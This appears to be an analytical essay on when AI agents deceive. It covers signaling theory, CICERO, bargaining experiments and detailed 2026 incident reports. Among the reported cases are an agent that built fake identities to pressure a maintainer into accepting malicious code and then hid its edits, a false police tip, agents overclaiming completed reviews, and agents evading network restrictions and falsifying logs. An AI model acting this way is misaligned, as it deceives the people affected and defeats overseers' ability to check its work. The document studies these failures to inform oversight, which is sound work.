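When a speaker can prove its claims, a listener can also learn from its silence. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains why, using an argument due to Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose locks have security grades from 1 to 5, and every supplier has a certificate that it can show or withhold. If buyers assumed that locks with withheld certificates were average, suppliers of grades 4 and 5 would show their certificates. The remaining locks would average grade 2, so suppliers of grade 3 would do the same. That would leave an average of 1.5, and suppliers of grade 2 would follow. Only suppliers of grade 1 gain nothing by showing their certificates, so buyers can infer that a silent supplier's locks are grade 1.

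For this to work, suppliers must be unable to forge certificates, buyers must know that every supplier has one, and everyone must agree on which grades are better. If some good suppliers never got a certificate, silence would be ambiguous. Copied, short-lived and anonymous agents can meet these conditions because the buyer relies on the certificate, not the agent. The buyer still has to check that the certificate belongs to the company that will deliver the locks.

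A costly signal can be credible without proof if it costs a liar more than an honest sender. Suppose a supplier offers to pay $100 for every lock that fails within a year. If 1% of good locks and 20% of bad ones fail, the warranty costs $1 per good lock and $20 per bad one. If buyers will pay $10 more for a lock with a warranty, only suppliers of good locks will offer one. Spending an hour of computing time on a sales pitch would not by itself separate good locks from bad, because the hour would cost the same whichever the agent was selling. A warranty also requires somebody who can still be found and made to pay when a lock fails, which rules out an anonymous agent acting only for itself.

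A seller that expects to deal with the same buyer again can lose future sales by lying. Suppose a lie would earn an extra $500 today but end the relationship, each later honest sale would earn $100, and after every sale there is a 90% chance of another. The expected value of future sales is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 × $100 = $900, so the seller earns more by being honest. If the chance of another sale is 80%, that value falls to $400 and lying is more profitable. The calculation assumes that the buyer discovers the lie and recognises the seller next time. On the July message board, a liar could have avoided recognition by abandoning its signing key and creating another.

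A company has an incentive to protect its future sales and may design its agent to do so, even if the agent exists for only an hour and has no future sales of its own. Using many copies of the agent can strengthen that incentive, because a lie by one copy is evidence about all the others and could lose the company many customers. But an individual copy will respond to that threat only if its design or training makes it take the company's losses into account.

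Penalties can give an agent a reason to be honest when it has no future business to lose. If an auditor catches one lie in ten, a fine must exceed $5,000 to deter a lie worth $500. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from claims that carry no penalty for lying to claims that are fully verifiable, and claims backed by fines fall between the two. Deposits work best for short-lived and anonymous agents, because a marketplace can collect the money before the agent disappears, but both sides must then trust the marketplace to judge disputes fairly.

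A buyer can also ask two informed advisers separately and compare their answers. Wolitzky shows that both may report honestly if the buyer responds to any disagreement with a decision that both advisers dislike. But they may also both give the same false report, since neither gains by correcting it alone. Two copies of one model are a poor choice of advisers because they might exaggerate by the same amount without communicating.

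### CICERO's promises

The board game Diplomacy is a hard test of cheap talk. Seven players negotiate in private, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, an AI system that played the game in natural language. Meta AI described it as a controllable dialogue model coupled with a strategic reasoning engine. The engine used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, then chose CICERO's moves and the moves CICERO would try to get its conversation partner to make. The dialogue model wrote messages to fit these moves, and filters were meant to remove messages that didn't fit.

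This design was meant to make CICERO's promises match its plans when it sent them, but CICERO could still break them because the engine could choose different moves later. FIPA's definition of "agree" had the same weakness.

Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Such a score could come from good negotiation or from better moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined this question in two dozen games between CICERO and people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. The researchers translated the messages into a formal representation of their meaning so they could separate talk about tactics from other conversation.

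CICERO's success came mostly from strategy. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, its score hardly changed when the researchers stopped it from sending messages or limited it to sending basic strategic information. It was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and harder to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said its messages resembled things Diplomacy players had said before and did not reflect what it was doing. If so, tying the messages to planned moves worked less well than Meta had intended.

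### Do language models play the cheap-talk game?

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model was told the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a short message. The researchers collected 39,569 responses and measured how much the messages revealed about which of 20 equal bands the state was in. In the table, 100% means a message identifies the band exactly. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

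| Bias | Most categories possible | Information conveyed in theory, at most | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a state of 0.40 as 0.52. They did not use vague categories. Telling them to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many categories the theory allowed, the reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and condition. The other models almost never did.

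Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the exaggeration gained the models nothing, because a listener could subtract it. But their listener was a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true states, which gave it the data to make that correction. If a listener had believed the number, a model could have got its preferred outcome by adding exactly its bias to the true state. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models failed to reason strategically or reasoned as if the listener would believe them. People in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

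### Bargaining with a better-informed opponent

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) also tested models as listeners. A buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from.

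The table shows the trials in which only the seller knew both limits, with the same model playing both sides. GPT-5.2 judged honesty and credulity on a scale from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 1 means the agent's statements were misleading but technically true. A credulity score of 2 means the agent evaluated claims critically, and 3 means it tended to trust them without pushing back. The last column gives the buyer's average share of the possible gain from trade.

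| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% |

The sellers' messages were a poor guide to their real limits. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The buyers were somewhat too trusting but still got more than half the gain. When only the buyer knew both sides' limits, the seller got 62% to 68% of the gain. Standard bargaining theory instead predicts that the better-informed side will usually do better.

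The offers explain most of this. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed side opened with a price the other side could not accept, because it didn't know the other's limit. The informed side knew that a deal was possible and made concessions to get one. The buyers could therefore believe misleading messages and still bargain hard. A judge who scores only how trusting the buyers sound will miss the hard bargaining.

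Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 bargain without messages. This removed about half of the uninformed buyer's advantage but made little difference to the uninformed seller's. If the informed seller's misleading messages had been working, the buyer should have done better without them. But the researchers removed both sides' messages at once, so the buyer may have lost the benefit of its own messages.

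More deception does not necessarily bring better results in other contests either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid against each other for contracts. One group of strong models won 80% of multi-round contests when the instructions didn't mention deception, and 66% when they explicitly allowed it.

Training can make an agent less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using only its share of the gain as the reward. When it was the informed buyer, training lowered the price by about 45% of the possible gain and its honesty score by 0.35. When it was the informed seller, training raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With the second method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money.

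Messages mattered more after training. Without them, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still got high prices when it made a sale, but only 2.5% of trials ended in a deal, down from 63% with messages. It demanded similar prices either way, so the messages seem to have helped it get the untrained buyer to accept them. Software that rejected every price above the buyer's limit could have prevented these losses without the buyer having to judge the seller's honesty.

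## When does an agent's message count as deception, and how often do agents deceive?

Whether a message is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what it is trying to make the hearer believe. A speaker who says something false may simply be wrong, and an agent can deceive someone while saying only true things.

### Four ways to leave a buyer with a false belief

Suppose a supplier has 300 locks in its warehouse, and its sales agent wants a hospital to believe locks are scarce so that it will order quickly.

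| | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something it believes is false, meaning the hospital to believe it | "We have three locks left." |
| Misleading with truths | States something true so that the hospital will infer something false | "Our last batch sold out in an hour." (It contained four locks.) |
| Concealment | Leaves out a fact so that the hospital will keep or form a false belief | Doesn't mention that 200 more locks arrive tomorrow |
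| Honest error | States something false that it believes is true | "We have three locks left," after a fault in the stock counter |

The difference between lying and deceiving matches Austin's distinction between a communicative act and its effect. An agent that lies by saying "We have three locks left" deceives the hospital only if the hospital believes it.

Concealment is the hardest of these to define, since every message leaves things out. An agent that refuses to say what another customer paid is withholding information openly, so the hospital knows that it lacks this information. An agent deceives by silence when it keeps quiet in order to leave the hospital with a false belief.

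### Reading intention from behaviour

These definitions refer to belief and intention, which we cannot directly observe in a language model. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions that refer only to behaviour. It represents a situation as a causal game, a diagram that shows what each agent decides, what it can observe and what its decisions affect.

On a common definition, a speaker S deceives a hearer T about P if three things are true:

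1. S does not believe P, and P is false.
2. T comes to believe P because of what S does.
3. S intends to cause that belief.

An agent's behaviour can be evidence of what it believes. If the sales agent says that three locks are left and then accepts an order for 50, it is acting as if it knew the warehouse was full. If it instead refuses the order and asks the factory for more, it seems to believe what it said.

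Under the test for intention, an agent acted to bring about an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the hospital already believes that only three locks are left because it has read this elsewhere. If the agent then drops the claim, it had been making it to produce that belief. But if it repeats the claim anyway, perhaps because every message includes a stock figure, producing the belief was not its aim.

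The same definitions cover deception without words. In the paper's example, one side chooses whether to retreat or defend, and the other chooses whether to attack. A weak side that defends only to look strong is trying to deceive its opponent.

One objection is that such definitions treat the results of optimisation as intentions. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that developers train language models to be plausible, helpful and safe, and that this training can reward vague answers. A model may then sound evasive without trying to mislead anyone.

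The test can distinguish habitual vagueness from vagueness that serves a purpose. It puts the model in a situation where vagueness can't affect what anyone believes. If the model is just as vague there, it has a habit. If it becomes vague only when a clear answer would expose something, the vagueness serves a purpose, and it doesn't matter to the hearer whether that purpose came from training or deliberation. The definition also makes no claim about consciousness.

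I think this answers the objection that the definition is empty, but the test is hard to apply in practice. It depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so we can rarely tell from the transcript of one conversation whether the agent deceived. Someone has to run the agent again with the circumstances changed.

### How a planner comes to lie

Cohen and Perrault's planner needs only a small alteration to become a liar. Suppose the agent wants the clerk to believe that the storeroom is locked, and the agent knows that it is unlocked. Working backwards:

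1. CONVINCE would give the clerk this belief. It requires the clerk to believe that the agent believes the storeroom is locked.
2. INFORM would achieve that. It requires the agent to believe that the storeroom is locked, which it does not.
3. The planner therefore looks for a way to meet this requirement. If it has a key, it can lock the door and then truthfully say so.

If INFORM no longer requires the speaker to believe what it says, it is available immediately. The plan is then complete at step 2, and the agent says, "The storeroom is locked." The goal, the other operators and the search method are unchanged, and the planner needs no operator for lying. The new plan also leaves out the trip to the door, so a planner that favors short plans will choose the lie unless lying is penalized in some way.

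Restoring the requirement prevents lies but not deception. An agent that can predict what the clerk will infer could say, "I saw the manager with the storeroom key," and let the clerk draw the wrong conclusion. In the burglar game, BEDA likewise used statements it judged true to steer its opponent to the wrong container.

A language model has no such requirement for a designer to restore or delete. Training can make false statements less likely, but the tendency to avoid them competes with the tendency to finish the task. Lying becomes more useful when the model can't reach its goal honestly and the remaining obstacle is another person's decision.

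### 1,100 games of Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger studied deception in a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which a few players are secretly impostors. The other players, called crewmates, win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates left. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

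Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. The researchers played 100 games in each of 11 arrangements, with four to eight players. Another model, Gemini, then sorted 34,882 utterances into Searle's five classes of speech act. Gemini labelled 98% of them as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Representatives, such as "I saw Red in Storage," made up 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates', and Gemini labelled none as declarations.

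The 98% figure is doubtful. In an initial check on 50 utterances, Gemini's labels agreed with those of two people 72% of the time. If Gemini labelled nearly everything in that sample a directive, as it did in the full set, the people must have labelled about a quarter of the utterances as something else. Gemini was also inconsistent across three passes over the full set, giving only 41% of utterances the same label every time.

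Gemini also sorted deceptive utterances by kind:

| Label | Definition | Share of deceptive utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal language that misleads while technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Stating something known to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Withholding relevant facts without saying anything false | 0.7% |
| Missing or uninterpretable | Output too broken to classify | 6.0% |

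These labels were more reliable. Gemini's labels matched people's on 86% of a sample of 50, while the two people agreed with each other on 73%. Across all three passes, 87% of utterances got the same label.

Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to outright lies. But directives such as "Let's all check Electrical next" are neither true nor false, so players who speak almost entirely in directives have few chances to state a falsehood. Concealment is also hard to find by labelling utterances, because the evidence is what the player left out. The researchers compared the deception labels of impostors and crewmates, but crewmates had no secret role to protect, so some of the "equivocation" was probably just vagueness. The published list of labels has no label for honest remarks, and the percentages show how deceptive utterances divide among the types, not how often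 utterances were deceptive.

Deception had no reliable effect on who won. Equivocation made up 93.4% of deceptive utterances in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, while falsification made up 1.7% in winning games and 2.3% in losing ones. Differences this small could be due to chance. A statistical model that predicted the winner from the amount of each kind of deception did little better than guessing. Impostors won most games, and crewmates' chances depended mainly on how many players they ejected, not on how much anyone talked.

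This result doesn't show that deception is ineffective, because falsehoods were too rare for the study to measure their effect well, and equivocation was so common that few games lacked it for comparison. Milkowski and Weninger also report that equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which they interpret as a response to suspicion. But a game with more ejections has more meetings, so it would contain more equivocation even if suspicion made no difference.

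The study tested one small model, already old when the paper came out, in a game whose rules require impostors to mislead. So it can't show whether a stronger agent would deceive when its task doesn't call for deception.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found such a case by accident. In July 2026, it was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*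 (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

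This clearly meets the definition of attempted deception. Mythos 5 had created the accounts, so its actions were inconsistent with believing that they belonged to independent people. The accounts could add pressure only if the maintainer thought they belonged to separate people. Editing the earlier activity was concealment. The attempt failed because the maintainer did not trust the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

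Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Like the altered planner, the agent needed somebody's approval and could get it by making that person believe something false. AISI's set-up made deception more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution, and the instructions did not specifically forbid manipulating people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

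### Did it think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it acted on that belief, its conduct was closer to an impostor's lie in *Among Us*. The false accounts would still be an attempt to deceive, but one aimed at a character the agent believed was there to be deceived.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their records with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.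 Then they either let the agent continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But clarifications did not reduce how often it attacked. With all 16, it continued to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

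The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is not itself a lie, because the answers came from separate continuations of the same record and what it said about the harm was true. But the gap weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If that belief had been guiding it, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have changed what it did. An explicit ban had a much larger effect than information about who would be harmed.

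Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it carry on. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the answer "simulated". For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. On this account, the agent may have believed that the maintainer was simulated, but "honest error" is still a poor description because the belief depended more on the task than on the evidence.

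Other models showed a similar gap. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude models had attacked real targets in other exercises because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September report on those incidents, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

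### Eight stronger models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the July incident was a one-off. They put eight models into 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and recorded whether each model targeted an outsider. The stages they tracked included creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often models reached the delivery stage and, when they stopped before it, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning.

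| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
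| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

These models are far more capable than Llama 3.2, and nobody had given them a role that required deceit, yet some went well beyond equivocation. Opus 4.8, for instance, created a fake identity in 27% of runs, although it tried to deliver code in only 8%. The *Among Us* result therefore gives little reason to expect stronger agents to limit themselves to vague language. However, the two studies measure different things, since one labelled sentences and the other recorded steps in an attack.

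A model can have a low rate in the table for reasons other than honesty. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver code, but mainly because it expected or met practical obstacles, so it might try where the obstacles are smaller. The newer Claude models recognised much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

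GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly said that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought the people were real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real project while saying that the people were simulated, so such statements are a weak reason to dismiss bad conduct in a test.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

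On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was taking an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information about the case, said "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and named the area. The page contained no description of a culprit. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

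Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip in October, and that they then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the behaviours it found, and says the cases it describes had minimal real-world impact.

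The message looks like a plain lie, but the definitions give different answers:

- **Honest error:** No. The model had not seen anyone, and nothing on the page suggested that it had.
- **Lying:** Probably, if a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. If the speaker must believe that the statement is false and want the hearer to accept it, the answer is unclear, because the model may have produced a typical tip without regard to whether it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of this kind "bullshit".
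- **Successful deception:** No. Nobody seems to have believed the tip.
- **Attempted deception:** Probably not. The model's task was to complete a form. Suppose it had known that nobody would read the tip. It would probably have written the same words, since the task would have been just as complete, so misleading the police was probably not its purpose.
- **Breach of a public commitment:** Yes, on Singh's account, because the model had no reason to know what it told the police.

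Whether this was attempted deception is a guess until someone reruns the test without the form's readers. Someone labelling the text by its wording might also get it wrong, because "may have information" is the kind of hedge that the *Among Us* study classified as equivocation.

A police investigator who believed the tip would have wasted the same amount of time whether or not the model meant to mislead. A definition based on intention identifies agents that will look for new ways to mislead people when the old ones fail. But it doesn't cover every false message that a designer needs to prevent, so a rule for agents that contact the public should also forbid unfounded statements.

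### How common is deception in ordinary use?

The rates in these studies don't establish how often agents deceive. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs in the real AISI exercise and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its simulated runs. The difference shows how much such figures depend on the set-up and on what researchers count. AISI cautioned that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

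In the largest search so far, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its own models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found four incidents, with no others as severe. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The scan is some evidence that serious attacks on outsiders are rare. But the transcripts came largely from evaluations, training and other internal work, and the scan first picked out those with signs of internet access. It would not have caught an agent that falsely told its user it had tested a program.

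Ordinary deception would also be harder to recognise than fake accounts. A wrong statement about a refund may be a lie or a mistake, and a message doesn't show which facts were left out. To estimate how often agents deceive, researchers would need a random sample of everyday conversations and a record of what the agent had seen before each statement. They would also need to replay the conversations to test whether the agent would have said the same thing if the hearer's belief made no difference to its task.

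## What can overseers learn from what agents say?

A user who reads "I tested the program and it works" cannot tell from that sentence whether the agent ran any tests. Overseers, meaning the users, developers and outside investigators who check on agents, have to compare what an agent says with what it did. They may also be able to compare what it wrote for different readers. Suppose an agent has to check 40 doors and checks only 25:

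| Text | Reader | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A person | "All the doors are locked." | To get the person to accept the work |
| Message | Another agent | "Skipped level 3. Can you take it?" | To get help |
| Reasoning | Nobody | "Level 3 is probably fine. Finish now." | To work out what to do next |

An agent's report to a person is meant to influence them, and the agent may benefit if they believe it, whether or not it is true. A message asking for help with a gap in the agent's work is also meant to influence its reader, but the agent has to reveal the gap to get that help. An overseer who sees both the report and the message can catch a false report.

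The agent doesn't write its reasoning to persuade anyone, so the reasoning is the best of the three for finding out why the agent stopped early. But the agent writes it to get to the next step, so it may leave out some of the agent's motives. The strongest evidence is usually the log of tool calls, which records the commands the agent ran and the results it got.

### How accurately do agents report their own work?

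*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with their tool calls. The researchers gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. Each job's files were short enough, taken together, for a model to read at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or a helper agent it had started.

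Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report disclosed the unopened files. The table shows the results for five of the models and the overall result.

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
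| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In total, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Grok-4.6 usually left out that its review was incomplete instead of denying it, so an overseer who looked only for false statements would think it fairly honest. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

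These figures don't show that the agents lied, since an agent may lose track of what it has read. Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that requires no judgement about intent. For a user deciding whether to ship a payments service, the fact that the report is wrong matters more than the reason it is wrong.

In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to use subagents. Agents that had to delegate opened more of the files, but a large majority of their incomplete reviews were still misleading about the gaps.

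Having someone who can check the result may help more. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done its job. In 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones, the agent claimed a success that had not happened, such as a refund missing from the database. In telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish that checking caused the difference.

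These figures are shares of failures, but a user who reads "Your refund is on its way" doesn't know whether the agent has failed. If we assume every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of such claims were false in airline and retail conversations, and 0.4% in telecom.

Having another language model read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Given one false success and one real one, the best of Advani's AI judges would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to trust confident closing remarks. A simple program that counted words and word pairs reached 83% on unseen tasks, though it might do worse if agents changed their wording.

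Both studies used test tasks, but Smyth and colleagues also cite data from actual use. Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes they identified. This percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't measure how often users receive a false report.

### Posts alone, and posts with reasoning

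Two investigations of OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how much an overseer can learn from messages alone, and how much more from also reading the agents' reasoning. One covered the wiki where agents shared answers to timed questions, and the other the message board behind the attack on Hugging Face.

| | Wiki | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Four outside researchers | Three people from METR and Redwood Research, for six days at OpenAI |
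| Text they had | About 18,000 posts | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning |
| What others can check | The recovered posts, which the researchers published | What METR published, including at most 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning |

The wiki posts show what agents wrote and when. For example, one agent posted a trick for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked, but the posts alone cannot confirm that it did. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents its account as a best guess. It reports that it was unclear whether the agents' task was part of training or testing, and that the agents' reasoning would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

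They also couldn't be sure that they had found everything. Some deleted pages can't be recovered because the wikis did not save very short edits. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the four, told Fortune (2026) that later discoveries pointed to agent activity both before and after the period they had covered.

Public traces may not even reveal whose agents left them. An October 2026 report in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, describes a possible new task that involved searching historical newspapers. The report lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

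The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack let METR connect messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR's tools found the exact action that produced 93 and identified the likely writer of another six. This corrected some basic misreadings. For example, the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a group project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

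The reasoning also revealed mistaken beliefs that the messages did not show. The agent that started the board thought the others had discovered messaging at the same time, and apparently did not realise it had inspired them. Someone who read only the posts might have assumed it knew it was starting something.

Reasoning can also show what an agent considered and decided against. An agent that never thinks of warning a human sends the same messages as one that thinks of it but doesn't. METR could tell them apart from their reasoning, and found that a few agents had considered giving a warning. One mentioned exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task. Another saw no user it could notify.

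The investigation also found that most of the agents in the attack wanted to know how an automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The usual explanation, which a journalist at Platformer had believed, was that they wanted the answer key, but they could already work out the answers before the attack began.

This is strong evidence about what many agents were trying to do, because their stated aims fit their messages and projects. It is weaker evidence about why a particular agent joined. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. The reason an agent writes down may not be the one that guides its actions, as with Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated.

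METR's conclusions also depended on which transcripts it had. It began with about 80 and later had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. When the investigators went back for a fuller set, they discovered that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

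METR estimates that even the final set captured only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could redact non-public information, and had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question it. Lawsuits may give outsiders another way to get such records. The law firm Steptoe notes that the messages agents leave for each other could have legal consequences, since US court rules on what a party must hand over extend to data.

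### Who reads the transcripts?

Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read all 1,300. METR therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This cost roughly $400,000 and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

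METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the transcripts and analyses were hard to understand, so they often had to defer to the agents.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and gave the code a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

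Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the analysis agents lying but isn't confident that it would have. An overseer could have a different developer's model read the same transcripts and then examine the disagreements by hand. Advani's results suggest that this model should also check logs and databases instead of relying on the agents' own descriptions.

### Shorthand, compressed files and vectors

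The July board was hard to read, even though much of its text was in English. The agents wrote messages as directory names, which had a length limit, so they left out words and used private terms. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have and so expected the scorer to disqualify it. Other copies of the same or similar models often understood such messages at once. METR needed the surrounding transcript to interpret many of them, and never worked out what one agent meant by "binding the forge".

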